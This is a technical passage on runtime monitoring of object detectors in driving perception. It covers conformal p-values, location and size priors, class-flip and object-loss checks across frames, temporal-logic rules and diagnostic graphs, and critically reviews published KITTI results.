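A density cutoff has no known false-alarm rate. The conformal p-value supplies one by ranking the new box among boxes known to be correct. Take a score $S$ that is high for ordinary boxes, such as the density, and compute it for $n$ reference boxes from images that played no part in fitting the density. If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are their scores, then

$p = \dfrac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1}$

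The monitor raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. If a correct new box is exchangeable with the references, the probability of a false alarm on it is at most $\alpha$. The proof by Lee and colleagues again relies on ranks, with each of the $n+1$ scores equally likely to be among the lowest. The guarantee holds for any score, even one from a badly fitted density. The references should be correct detections rather than labels.

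With 19 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so the monitor can never raise an alarm at the 1 per cent level, which requires at least 99 references. In a region with no references, the p-value is 1 and no box raises an alarm, which is the opposite of what the dictionary does. A location check should therefore rank boxes across the whole class by the label density of their regions.

The guarantee holds on average over the reference sets the engineer might have collected. Lee and colleagues derive how the false-alarm rate varies from one set to another, assuming independent boxes and no ties. By their formula, about one in seven monitors with 99 references and a 1 per cent target would have an actual false-alarm rate above 2 per cent. With 999 references, the typical deviation from the target is about 0.3 percentage points.

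Suppose the monitor reliably flags only 1 per cent of correct boxes. A detector that reports ten correct boxes per frame at ten frames a second produces 100 boxes a second, so the monitor still raises one false alarm a second on average. Lowering this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 360,000 boxes. To reach that rate, the smallest-to-largest interval would need about 720,000 independent labels in every region, and the conformal p-value would need about 360,000 references.

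Alarms about the same object come in bursts, because a pedestrian who is unusually tall in one frame is still unusually tall in the next. The bursts don't change the average alarm rate, but they make it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row, which would cut a rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in a million if frames were independent. Treating all the alarms about one object as a single event makes more sense, but it requires a tracker.

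### Position and size compared with confidence

A monitor that flagged a random 1 per cent of boxes would satisfy the same guarantee and be useless. A label prior helps find errors only if position and size carry information that the detector's confidence score lacks. Otherwise, the engineer could raise the confidence threshold instead.

In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) tested this on three detectors and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For one detector, they found that the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct boxes grew towards the edges of the image. They then corrected the scores with and without information about the boxes. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces a score with the share of correct boxes among earlier boxes with similar scores. The extended version also requires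 those boxes to have a similar position or size. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points.

| Detector | By position: confidence only | Position added | By size: confidence only | Size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| R-FCN | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| SSD | 5.8 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 6.5 |

Adding size helped noticeably, but adding position helped only a little. Two other correction methods gained almost nothing from position. Ordinary calibration gave the largest improvement, cutting Faster R-CNN's gap by position from 18.9 to 5.1 points without using position. When Küppers and colleagues added position and size together, histogram binning stopped helping, because each new quantity multiplies the number of bins and leaves fewer boxes in each. A label prior with a fine grid has the same problem.

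Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that average precision is highest when boxes are ranked by their true probability of being correct. If a score of 0.6 corresponds to a different probability for small boxes than for large ones, the order is wrong and the detector loses average precision. Correcting this box-size bias changed the average precision of nine detectors by between −0.1 and +0.6 points, and the two that first propose regions and then classify them gained nothing. The bias also appeared on the training images, so an engineer can estimate it without collecting new labels.

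Results on driving images are more encouraging but less specific. In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) trained a second model to predict which of a detector's boxes were correct, using the score and dozens of other measurements. On KITTI, with one detector and a confidence threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 90.4 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for a model that used only the score. The position of a box's bottom edge had a correlation of 0.41 with how well the box matched a label, which is plausible because the bottom edge indicates distance when the camera is on a car. The correlation was higher for the score (0.82) and the number of overlapping candidate boxes (0.71). Schubert and colleagues did not test position and size separately from the other measurements, so the gain may come mostly from the candidate boxes.

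Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, trained models to rescore a detector's candidate boxes on photographs of crowds, adding groups of inputs one at a time. With class scores alone, the detector found 5,708 of 7,278 people and produced 1,424 unmatched boxes. Adding six measurements of position, size and shape raised the matches to 5,719 and lowered the unmatched boxes to 1,408. With a comparison to the detector's original output added as well, the detector found another 275 people but also produced 96 more unmatched boxes. Position and size contributed almost nothing, much as in Hoiem and colleagues' control experiment, which also used photographs from many viewpoints.

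Having few labels in a region may still indicate that a detector is weak there. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) reports that detectors perform worse near the image border, and that differences in object size do not clearly explain it. In *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023), more training samples in the weaker zone narrowed the gap. This supports being cautious about regions with few labels. But some of the weakness may come from missed objects, which produce no box to check, and most boxes in a weak zone can still be correct.

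None of these experiments isolates the effect of position and size for a camera fixed to a car, where a label prior should work best. For photographs from varied viewpoints, the evidence suggests that size adds a little to the confidence score and position adds very little. Those studies measured average performance over all boxes, so they could miss a benefit on rare but absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in the sky.

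### Geometry as a comparison group

Lee and colleagues use size and border contact only to choose the comparison group, not as signs of an error. Their method, PLUM, searches the detector's internal features for evidence of an unknown object, such as a giraffe that the detector reports as a horse.

The comparison group matters because feature distances depend on the size of the box. In a constructed example, Lee and colleagues give small boxes of known objects an average distance of 10 and large ones an average of 0, and place unknown objects 2 units farther out in both groups. A single threshold then rejects many small known objects and misses all the large unknown ones. AUROC, the chance that a random unknown object looks more suspicious than a random known one, is 71 per cent when all boxes are compared together and 92 per cent when each box is compared only with boxes of its own size.

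PLUM takes features from the last layer before those that serve only the known classes, averages them inside the box, and scales the result to length one. It then measures the distance to the nearest class average, allowing for how the features normally vary together. PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups, using four size levels and whether the box touches the image border. Within each group, it removes any remaining trend with box area and computes the conformal p-value.

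Lee and colleagues tested it on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on either everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) or driving images (BDD100K). They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in every group.

| | Pascal VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by group, all boxes compared together | 0.05 to 20.1% | 0 to 36.6% |
| False alarms by group, PLUM | 0.8 to 7.5% | 2.6 to 5.8% |
| AUROC, all boxes compared together | 74.2% | 94.4% |
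| AUROC, PLUM | 93.0% | 96.3% |

When Lee and colleagues grouped the boxes in the driving images by size alone, one group had a false-alarm rate of 36.2 per cent. Also separating the boxes at the border lowered that rate. The guarantee does not strictly apply to these results, because the references came from images that the detector had trained on, but the rates stayed fairly close to the target.

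At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, PLUM still accepted between 14 and 44 per cent of unknown objects, depending on the datasets. The test counted every detection on an ordinary image as known, even a ghost object or a van reported as a car, so it measures how well PLUM finds unknown objects, not detector errors in general. With one pair of datasets, PLUM also separated the background boxes of one dataset from those of the other, with an AUROC of 73.5 per cent where chance would give 50. These boxes contained no object, so part of PLUM's success on that pair came from differences between the photographs.

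In an experiment with another detector, Deformable DETR, using geometry this way lowered PLUM's AUROC on the driving images to 94.4 per cent, from 95.8 when all boxes were compared in a single group. About a third of the unknown objects touched the border, compared with only 2.7 per cent of the known ones, so grouping boxes by border contact discarded evidence that an object was unknown. But with a single group, 16.8 per cent of the known objects at the border raised a false alarm, compared with 4.6 per cent elsewhere. A label prior that treats border positions as suspicious likewise helps detect unknown objects but raises more false alarms on known objects at the border.

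### Checking boxes in three dimensions

Geometry can provide stronger evidence when the monitor knows where the ground is. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, check whether a three-dimensional box really contains a car. They compute an "energy", a number that is zero for a perfect fit and grows with every violation of four prior assumptions:

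- The car stands on the ground.
- Its vertical axis is perpendicular to the ground, so that all its wheels can touch it.
- The lidar points inside the box fit the shape of a car, which the method adjusts from a set of computer models.
- The outline of that shape matches the outline that a separate network finds in the camera image.

These priors come from general knowledge about cars, not from label counts, so a car in a place where no training image had one can still pass. The terms for the ground are simple. If the bottom of the box is $d$ metres above the ground and the box tilts by an angle $\theta$, they are

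$E_{\text{height}} = d^2, \qquad E_{\text{tilt}} = (1 - \cos\theta)^2$

The monitor rejects boxes with an energy above 0.5. Without weights, the height term alone reaches this limit when the car floats about 0.7 metres above the ground, but the tilt term alone reaches it only when the car leans by 73 degrees. The tilt check is therefore very lenient unless it gets a large weight.

A box that passes the ground checks goes through two rounds of fitting. The first finds the car shape that best matches the lidar points. The second puts more weight on the ground terms and checks whether the shape still fits. This is meant to catch mislabeled objects, such as a truck that the detector reports as a car, because a flexible car shape might otherwise fit them by accident.

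Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold on an artificial mixture of correct and displaced boxes, some of which they had lifted off the ground. They tested the method on KITTI with MonoRUn, a detector that uses only camera images. They report far fewer false detections and a much higher average precision, but show the results in plots without giving counts. Some of the improvement must come from the lidar and the extra network, so it does not measure what the priors achieve alone. They also report fewer missed cars, which removing boxes cannot achieve. The fitted boxes may match the labels better, or the task may have been easier because the monitor only covers cars within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side.

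The method also rejected some real cars when movement or sensor noise distorted the lidar points. Its threshold has no associated false-alarm rate, but an engineer could obtain one by ranking each energy among those of correctly detected cars, as in the conformal p-value. Speed is a harder problem because the fitting took an average of 680 milliseconds per box on an ordinary processor, so ten boxes would take nearly seven seconds without parallel computation. About 70 per cent of that time was spent fitting the car shape, so the monitor runs the faster ground checks first.

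## Checking detections from one frame to the next

In video, a monitor can also compare detections with those in the previous frame, which usually shows the same objects a fraction of a second earlier. A car doesn't turn into a van in that time, and it rarely vanishes from the middle of an empty road. If the detector reports either event, it probably made an error in at least one of the two frames.

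A class-flip alarm shows which object changed class and between which two frames, so an engineer can open those frames and see what happened. Most other alarms are less specific. An out-of-distribution monitor flags a whole image, and a low confidence score doesn't show whether the class or the box is doubtful. Comparing frames also requires no training labels, so it works in places where there are too few labels for a prior.

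### Hiding the class before tracking

The monitor uses a tracker to identify which boxes show the same object across frames. A tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame and links it to a detection there. Standard trackers link only objects of the same class, on the assumption that the detector got the classes right.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a detector reports a car and a truck in one frame, then a truck and a van in the next, where the van is the same car misclassified. A standard tracker links the two trucks but finds no car to link to the earlier one, so it wrongly reports that a car disappeared and a van appeared.

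The Uber car in Tempe had a related weakness. Its software changed the woman's class several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". According to the NTSB's report, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path whenever the class changed.

Chen and colleagues call their solution post-algorithm abstraction, because it loosens an algorithm that runs after the detector. It has five steps:

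1. Hide the class of every detected object.
2. Track each object from frame $t-1$ to frame $t$ without using its class.
3. Collect every detection in frame $t$ whose centre lies within a radius δ of the tracked position. These candidates form the support set.
4. Restore the classes of the candidates.
5. Raise an alarm if no candidate has the object's original class.

If $p(x)$ is the tracked position of object $x$ and $c(y)$ is the centre of detection $y$, the support set is

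$S_\delta(x) = \{\,y : \lVert c(y) - p(x) \rVert \le \delta\,\}$

In the example, the tracker now links the car to the van, and the comparison reveals the flip.

The monitor uses a support set because hiding the class makes tracking harder. When two vehicles are close together, the tracker may link the truck to the van by mistake, and comparing only that pair would raise a false alarm about the truck. With a large enough radius, the truck's support set contains both the van and the truck, so the monitor raises no alarm. The car's support set contains the same two vehicles, but neither is a car, so the monitor still reports the flip.

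### What the bound on tracking error guarantees

Chen and colleagues claim that if the tracked position is never more than δ away from the real object, "the monitor can guarantee to detect class flips". This is not true in general, because one neighbouring object of the original class can hide a flip.

Suppose a car's centre is 400 pixels from the left edge of the image in frame $t-1$ and 410 pixels in frame $t$, and another vehicle's centre is at 460 pixels in frame $t$. All the centres are at the same height, and the tracker returns the position of one of the detections. The table shows how the monitor treats the first car.

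| Detections in frame $t$ | Tracker links the car to | δ = 0 | δ = 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van at 410, truck at 460 | 410 (right) | correct alarm | correct alarm |
| Van at 410, car at 460 | 410 (right) | correct alarm | missed flip |
| Car at 410, truck at 460 | 460 (wrong) | false alarm | no alarm, correctly |
| Van at 410, car at 460 | 460 (wrong) | missed flip | missed flip |

The second row contradicts the guarantee. The tracker makes no error, so the bound holds for any δ. But with a radius of 60 pixels, the support set also contains the other car, so the monitor finds the original class among the candidates and raises no alarm.

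The third row shows that the bound prevents false alarms about objects that the detector found again with the same class. The new detection of such an object lies within δ of the tracked position, so it is in the support set. The set therefore contains the original class, and the monitor raises no alarm. The bound does not prevent missed flips.

To guarantee that a flip is caught, it is enough to also require that no other detection of the original class lies within 2δ of the object's new position. The tracked position is at most δ from the object, so any other detection of that class is more than δ from the tracked position and stays out of the support set. This condition often fails in traffic. For example, if a neighbouring car and truck swap classes, both flips can go unnoticed.

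Increasing the radius δ can only add candidates, so it can remove alarms but not create them, except when it changes a reported loss to a reported flip. A larger δ makes the monitor less dependent on correct links but causes it to miss more flips. Chen and colleagues set δ to 0 in their experiments to exclude nearby objects, and they attribute the few false alarms about flips to this choice. With δ = 0, there is normally one candidate per object, so the monitor again compares single pairs.

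Scaling the radius δ with the size of the box would work better than fixing it in pixels, because nearby objects move farther in the image between frames and so need a larger radius than distant ones. With a focal length of 700 pixels, two cars parked side by side, 2.5 metres apart, are 175 pixels apart in the image at a distance of 10 metres, but only 44 pixels apart at 40 metres. A fixed radius of 60 pixels would hide flips between such neighbours beyond about 29 metres.

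The monitor could also match each detection to only one object from the previous frame. If that frame had two cars and the current one has a car and a van, the two cars cannot both have kept their class. This rule would catch the flip in the second row of the table, although it could not identify which car's class had changed. It would still miss cases where two objects swap classes.

### Objects that disappear

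If the detector misses an object completely, the support set may be empty. An empty set doesn't contain the original class, so every such loss would be a class flip under the printed definition. An implementation therefore has to check for an empty set first and, if it finds one, report an object loss.

Chen and colleagues treat a loss at the left or right side of the image as normal, because objects leave the camera's view there.

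How wide these sides should be depends on speed. Suppose the camera car and an oncoming car each travel at 50 kilometres an hour and the camera takes ten frames a second, so the distance between them shrinks by 2.8 metres per frame. In one frame, the near side of the oncoming car is 2.6 metres to the left of the camera and its rear is 5.7 metres ahead. In a KITTI image, the centre of its visible part is about 150 pixels from the left edge, just outside the 138-pixel-wide outermost column of Chen and colleagues' grid. One frame later, the car has left the image. If the monitor counted only the outermost column as the side, it would raise a false alarm.

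Objects also disappear legitimately in the middle of the image. A pedestrian steps behind a parked van, or a car drives so far away that the detector can no longer find it. The monitor could suppress some of the resulting false alarms by checking whether a closer object now covers the expected position, but a ghost detection in front of a real pedestrian would then also suppress the alarm when the detector loses that pedestrian.

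Neighbours can mask a loss just as they mask a flip. If the detector misses a car and another car is within δ of the missed car's tracked position, the support set contains a car and the monitor raises no alarm. If the neighbour is a van, the monitor detects the error but reports it as a flip instead of a loss.

The comparison runs forward from the earlier frame, so it doesn't check an object that has just appeared. A false detection that lasts one frame therefore raises an alarm only when it disappears, as with the ghost truck in the dictionary example.

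### Which frame is wrong

A class flip shows that an object's label changed between two frames, but not which label is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples from KITTI, the detector labels a bus first as a truck and then as a tram. KITTI puts buses and trucks in the same class, so the first label was right and the second was wrong. The alarm would have been the same if the labels had come in the opposite order. If a detector labels a van as a car for twenty frames and then switches to the correct class, the alarm comes in the first correct frame. A system that deleted the flagged box would remove a correct detection.

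The frame-to-frame check misses errors that the detector repeats in every frame. The traffic light that the label prior caught would pass this check as long as the detector kept reporting it as a van. If the detector briefly reports a car as a van, the label prior will often accept it, but the frame-to-frame check can flag the change. The main reason to run both checks is that each can catch errors the other misses.

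A longer window can help to decide which frame is wrong. If the detector reports car, van, car and at most one answer is wrong, the error must be in the middle frame. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a general version of this argument, which comes from research on computers whose processors test one another. To identify up to $t$ faulty outputs with certainty from pairwise tests, a system needs at least

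$n \ge 2t + 1$

outputs. Two frames are therefore not enough to identify even one error, while three can identify one and five can identify two.

Having enough frames is not sufficient, because the monitor must also compare each output with at least $t$ others. If it compares only consecutive frames, the first frame has a single neighbour, so the guarantee never covers more than one error, however long the window is. Suppose the answers are van, truck, car, car, car and at most two are wrong. Comparing neighbours shows that the second answer is wrong, but the first could still be right. Comparing the first frame directly with the third shows that the first answer is wrong too.

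All of this assumes a limit on the number of errors, which nobody knows in operation. If each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five frames would be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. But errors, like false alarms, tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the detector always repeats its error, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, so voting doesn't help. If it calls a van a car in four of five frames, voting discards the only correct answer.

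Known error rates also help identify an object when its label changes between frames. Suppose the detector labels 10 per cent of vans as cars but only 1 per cent of cars as vans, and errors are independent between frames. The probability of the label "car" followed by "van" is then 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 for a real car and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for a real van. If both classes are equally common, the object is about nine times as likely to be a van as a car. If cars are ten times as common as vans, the odds are almost even.

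### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can write requirements for longer sequences in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "in the previous frame" and "always". *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks these requirements during operation. The requirements can refer to each object's class, confidence score and box, and to the identity number a tracker assigns it.

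One of their rules requires consistent detections. In words, if an object has a confidence score above 0.8 and is not near the image margins, the same object must have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. In slightly simplified symbols:

$\forall i:\ \big(P(i) > 0.8 \,\wedge\, \text{inside}(i)\big) \Rightarrow \ominus\, \exists j:\ \big(j = i \,\wedge\, P(j) > 0.7\big)$

Here $P$ is the confidence score, $\text{inside}$ means away from the margins, and $\ominus$ means "in the previous frame". The rule is similar to the flicker assertions that engineers run on recorded video.

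The PerceMon rule reacts to a missed detection later than Chen and colleagues' loss check does. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the first frame, misses her in the second and finds her again in the third, the loss check raises an alarm in the second frame. The PerceMon rule raises one only in the third, because she was not detected in the frame before. If the detector never finds her again, the PerceMon rule never raises an alarm. The rule flags a ghost when it first appears, but it also flags a real child who runs out from behind a parked car if the first detection of the child has high confidence.

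A second rule requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30 per cent. The printed formula is weaker, because it requires only that *some* object in the previous frame meet the condition "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap". A different object always meets this condition, because the "if" part is false. A pedestrian whose box jumps across the image would therefore pass whenever the previous frame also contained a car. Replacing "some" with "every" fixes the formula.

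The same language can express the class-flip check as a rule that an object with the same identity number must have the same class in both frames. The result then depends on the tracker, because one that uses classes to assign the numbers may give the van a new number, and the rule would never compare it with the car.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their rules in a driving simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. With ten objects, evaluating a rule took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, not counting the detector and tracker. They report only evaluation times, not how many detector errors the rules found. Evaluation time can grow exponentially with the number of objects that a rule refers to at once, so a rule about pairs of objects takes much less time than one about groups of five.

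Some rules apply to future frames instead of past ones. For example, one rule requires that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. The monitor may detect a violation as early as the next frame, but it needs all five to confirm that the rule held. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 45 miles per hour travels 10 metres in that time.

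### Combining tests in a diagnostic graph

A rule can fail without showing which component caused the failure. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many tests in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results.

Suppose a camera detector labels an object a car in one frame and a van in the next, while a lidar detector labels it a car in the second frame. The camera's second label conflicts with both its first label and the lidar label. One fault, a wrong second camera label, would explain both conflicts. If that label were correct, the other two would both have to be wrong. The graph therefore attributes the fault to the second camera label. The two camera frames alone would not be enough to show which label was wrong.

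The smallest explanation can still be wrong. Antonante and colleagues note that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, so a comparison between them passes. This is a greater concern for two frames from one detector, because the same network processes both. A second viewpoint, as in the stereo comparison that Rahman and colleagues describe, also gives some independence, but the same detector may still process both views.

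Another version of the graph allows for unreliable tests. The engineer uses labelled runs to estimate each test's probability of detecting a fault and its probability of a false alarm. The monitor then looks for the most probable set of faults instead of the smallest.

A temporal diagnostic graph joins the graphs of several moments and adds tests between them. In their 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues calculated how this changes the number of faults that tests can identify in part of a system that estimates a vehicle's position. At a single moment, the tests could identify one faulty module with certainty. With three moments joined over 0.02 seconds, the tests could identify three faulty outputs among nine.

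The general theorem in the 2022 paper guarantees only that a joined graph can identify at least as many faults in total as the weakest of its single graphs. If each single graph can identify one fault, the theorem guarantees that the joined graph can identify at least one in the whole window, however many frames it covers. So adding frames does no harm, but any gain depends on the tests between frames.

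Antonante and colleagues tried the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their 18 tests compared the outputs of camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion in pairs, looking for missing or ghost objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. The temporal version linked two moments, using each object's speed to estimate how far it had moved between them. It identified faults slightly better than the non-temporal version.

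The test for missing and ghost objects compares only the number of objects in the area that both outputs cover. If one output misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost car elsewhere, the counts agree and the test passes. A car that drives into the area between frames changes the count even if both outputs are correct. Matching individual objects, as the tests for position and class do, would avoid the first problem but not the second.

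### Temporal rules with a statistical guarantee

None of these methods reveals an error that repeats in every frame and every sensor. To account for such errors, a monitor needs recordings with known ground truth. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to add a safety margin to temporal rules.

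Their rules concern physical quantities, such as the clearance in front of a vehicle. For a rule that must hold throughout the last $K$ steps, the score is the smallest margin in that window:

$\rho_t = \min_{0 \le j \le K} h_{t-j}$

Here $h$ is the amount by which the vehicle meets the requirement at one step. If the clearance exceeds the required distance by 3.0, 2.1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 metres over five steps, the score is 0.8. A negative score means the vehicle broke the rule.

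A neural network estimates the score from images. On separate calibration recordings, the monitor measures how far the estimates exceed the true values and derives a conformal margin $q$, much like the cutoff of a conformal p-value. During operation, it subtracts $q$ from each new estimate. If the estimate is 0.8 metres and the margin is 0.5 metres, the result is 0.3 metres, and the monitor certifies that the rule holds. If the margin is 1 metre, the result is negative, and the monitor reports "uncertain".

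The calibration uses true values instead of the previous frame, so an error that lasts for a whole recording can still widen the margin. The guarantee holds even though consecutive frames are similar, because it requires only that whole recordings are exchangeable. A weaker version holds with 90 per cent probability at a random moment of a new recording, and a stronger version holds with the same probability at every moment of the recording simultaneously.

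Hoxha and colleagues compare two designs. The rolling monitor estimates the current value at each step and stores the results, while the semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the smallest value in the window. In a simulated street crossing, the rolling monitor needed a margin of 0.21 for a two-step window and 2.25 for a 17-step window, because a longer window has more stored estimates that could be wrong. The semantic-basis monitor needed 0.33 and 0.56 for the same windows. All the steps were safe, but with the longer window the semantic-basis monitor certified 87 per cent of them and the rolling monitor 60 per cent.

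Another experiment used driving recordings from Waymo, but gave the monitors small bird's-eye pictures drawn from the recorded positions. It therefore did not include an object detector or its errors. Applying the method to detected boxes would require calibration recordings with correct labels and a new margin whenever the detector changed.

The Waymo results also show that an average guarantee can give little protection against rare failures. One rule held 96 per cent of the time. Both monitors met the 90 per cent target overall, but on the steps where the rule was broken, the semantic-basis monitor wrongly certified it as satisfied 32 per cent of the time and the rolling monitor 10 per cent. Under the stronger guarantee, neither monitor wrongly certified a step in the test, but the share of steps certified fell from 85 to 52 per cent for the semantic-basis monitor and from 72 to 46 per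 cent for the rolling monitor.

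## Tests on driving video with injected and real errors

Chen and colleagues tested the label prior and the frame-to-frame check on KITTI in two experiments. In the first, they put errors into correct labels and counted how many the monitor found. In the second, they ran a real detector, a fine-tuned Faster R-CNN, and reviewed each alarm by hand. The results date from 2021, and Faster R-CNN is a design from the mid-2010s.

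The dictionary was built from eleven KITTI scenarios and tested on others. The grid had 54 regions, the dictionary covered single frames (λ = 1), and the frame-to-frame check used a radius of zero (δ = 0). KITTI's videos all come from one car, which suits a prior built from labels.

### Errors injected into correct labels

Chen and colleagues randomly changed the classes and boxes of labelled objects, then ran the monitor on the altered labels as if a detector had produced them. They knew where every error was, so they could calculate precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of errors that raised an alarm).

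| Error | Injected | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 34 | 27 | 5 | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Abnormal size | 50 | 47 | 6 | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Object loss | 112 | 109 | 10 | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Class flip | 180 | 180 | 2 | 98.9% | 100% |

Across all rows, the label prior found 74 of 84 location and size errors, and the frame comparison found 289 of 292 losses and flips.

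The location check did worst on both measures. Chen and colleagues attribute its low precision to a lack of variety in the eleven scenarios. Some correct objects in the test videos appeared in regions where the dictionary had no label for their class, and each raised a false alarm. The researchers expect that labels from more scenarios and other datasets would improve the results.

That explains the five false alarms but not the seven misplaced boxes that passed. A misplaced box passes when its class already has labels of about the same size in the region where it lands, and more scenarios would make this more common.

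A rough calculation shows what the recall figure depends on. If an object's class has labels in $m$ of the 54 regions and its box moves to another region at random, the chance that it lands in a region without labels is

$\dfrac{54 - m}{53}$

With $m = 12$ this is 79 per cent, the same as the measured recall, and with $m = 20$ it is 64 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not specify how far they moved the boxes, so the match may be a coincidence. But for random moves, recall mostly measures how much of the image a class leaves empty. The sample is also small, with 27 of 34 errors found, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall runs from about 63 to 90 per cent.

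The perfect score for class flips is less impressive because the test makes linking easy. Changing a label's class does not move its box, so the tracker has accurate boxes to link in both frames. Once they are linked, any change of class normally raises an alarm if the radius is zero. A real detector also shifts its boxes and misses some, which makes linking harder.

### What random errors leave out

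Injecting errors is a good way to check that a monitor works as designed, because engineers know how many errors there are and can produce plenty of a kind that rarely occurs. Ferreira and colleagues list this experiment among those that apply artificial perturbations to real driving data. However, random changes to labels are a poor substitute for a detector's own errors.

The main problem for the label prior is that a detector learns from the same images that supply the dictionary, so its false detections will tend to appear in familiar places and at familiar sizes. If it reports a litter bin on the pavement as a pedestrian, the box is roughly where pedestrians usually are and only a little too small. The false pedestrians that remained in Hoiem and colleagues' results were of this kind. If 90 of 100 false detections have a normal place and size for their class, the label prior can catch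 at most the other ten, however well it does on random errors.

The monitor's recall also depends on how large the errors are. If the training pedestrians in a region were 60 to 140 pixels tall and a real pedestrian there is 100 pixels tall, the monitor raises an alarm for a box 30 or 300 pixels tall. But a 70-pixel box with its width shrunk in proportion passes, even though its intersection over union with the correct box is at most 0.49, below the usual matching threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not report how much they changed the sizes, so their recall of 94 per cent could reflect mostly gross errors.

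The injected flips and losses used to test the comparison of frames don't include errors that last from an object's first frame to its last. The 97 per cent recall for losses therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector never found.

The precision figures from this experiment have a different weakness, because they depend on how many errors the experimenters injected. With twice as many location errors and the same recall, the monitor would have raised 54 correct alarms and the same five false ones, and precision would have risen from 84 to 92 per cent. With half as many, it would have dropped to about 73 per cent. The share of correct boxes that raise an alarm does not depend on the number of injected errors, but Chen and colleagues do not give the number of unaltered objects needed to calculate it. A few of the false alarms may have been justified, since KITTI's own labels contain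 errors.

### Alarms on a real detector

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the fine-tuned detector on five scenarios with different roads and traffic, and checked by hand whether each alarm was correct. They list the results by scenario. The totals and percentages in the table below are calculated from their figures for all five.

| Alarm | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
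| Abnormal location | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Abnormal size | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Object loss | 486 | 79 | 86% |
| Class flip | 153 | 14 | 92% |
| All alarms | 685 | 101 | 87% |

Precision was fairly steady, ranging from 85 per cent in the worst scenario to 94 per cent in the best. These results are better evidence than those from injected errors, because all the alarms came from a detector's own mistakes.

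The result on real detector output is also much less favourable to the label prior, which produced only 54 of the 786 alarms, or about 7 per cent. The comparison of frames produced the other 732. In the first experiment, location and size errors made up 22 per cent of the total, but only because Chen and colleagues injected them in that proportion. On real output, the location check raised four alarms in five scenarios. All four were correct, but a check that was right only half the time would also get all four right one time in sixteen.

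The location check may have raised few alarms because real errors occur in plausible places, as expected, or because the detector rarely made mistakes about single boxes. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many wrong boxes passed the check.

One error can also raise many alarms. A single vehicle that the detector alternately labels a car and a van can raise dozens of flip alarms, and a badly drawn box can raise a size alarm in every frame until the vehicle leaves the image. One scenario accounts for 78 of the 153 correct flip alarms, and another for 25 of the 42 correct size alarms. Chen and colleagues do not report how many different objects caused the alarms.

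Object losses make up 72 per cent of all alarms, and their number depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. A distant car that scores close to the threshold drops out whenever its score dips below it, and each dropout can raise an alarm. A lower threshold would prevent many of these losses but admit more false detections. Chen and colleagues do not report the threshold they used.

Losses also account for 79 of the 101 false alarms. The paper does not explain these 79, but hidden objects and cars that leave the image quickly are likely causes.

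In their introduction, Chen and colleagues give the monitors a "success rate of 84%" on KITTI with this detector. They do not explain how they calculated the figure, and it does not match the pooled precision of 87 per cent. The precision of the location alarms in the first experiment and of the size alarms in the second both round to 84 per cent, but neither result covers both checks. The experiment on real detections did not measure the share of detector errors that the monitors catch, so the 84 per cent cannot be read as that share.

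### Errors that raised no alarm

Reviewing alarms can measure precision but not recall, because nobody checks the detections that passed. If each of the 685 correct alarms reflects a separate error, the same table of alarms would mean that the monitor caught 69 per cent of errors if the detector made 1,000 in all, but 14 per cent if it made 5,000.

Measuring the missed errors would have taken more work but would have been feasible. Where KITTI provides labels for a video, a program can match every detection against them and list the errors that raised no alarm. The labels are incomplete, so a person would still have to check the doubtful cases.

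A reviewer can also check a random sample of the boxes that passed. If 20,000 boxes passed and 10 of the 500 sampled are wrong, there are probably around 400 wrong boxes in total. Sampling boxes doesn't reveal missed objects, so the reviewer also has to search some whole frames for objects that have no box.

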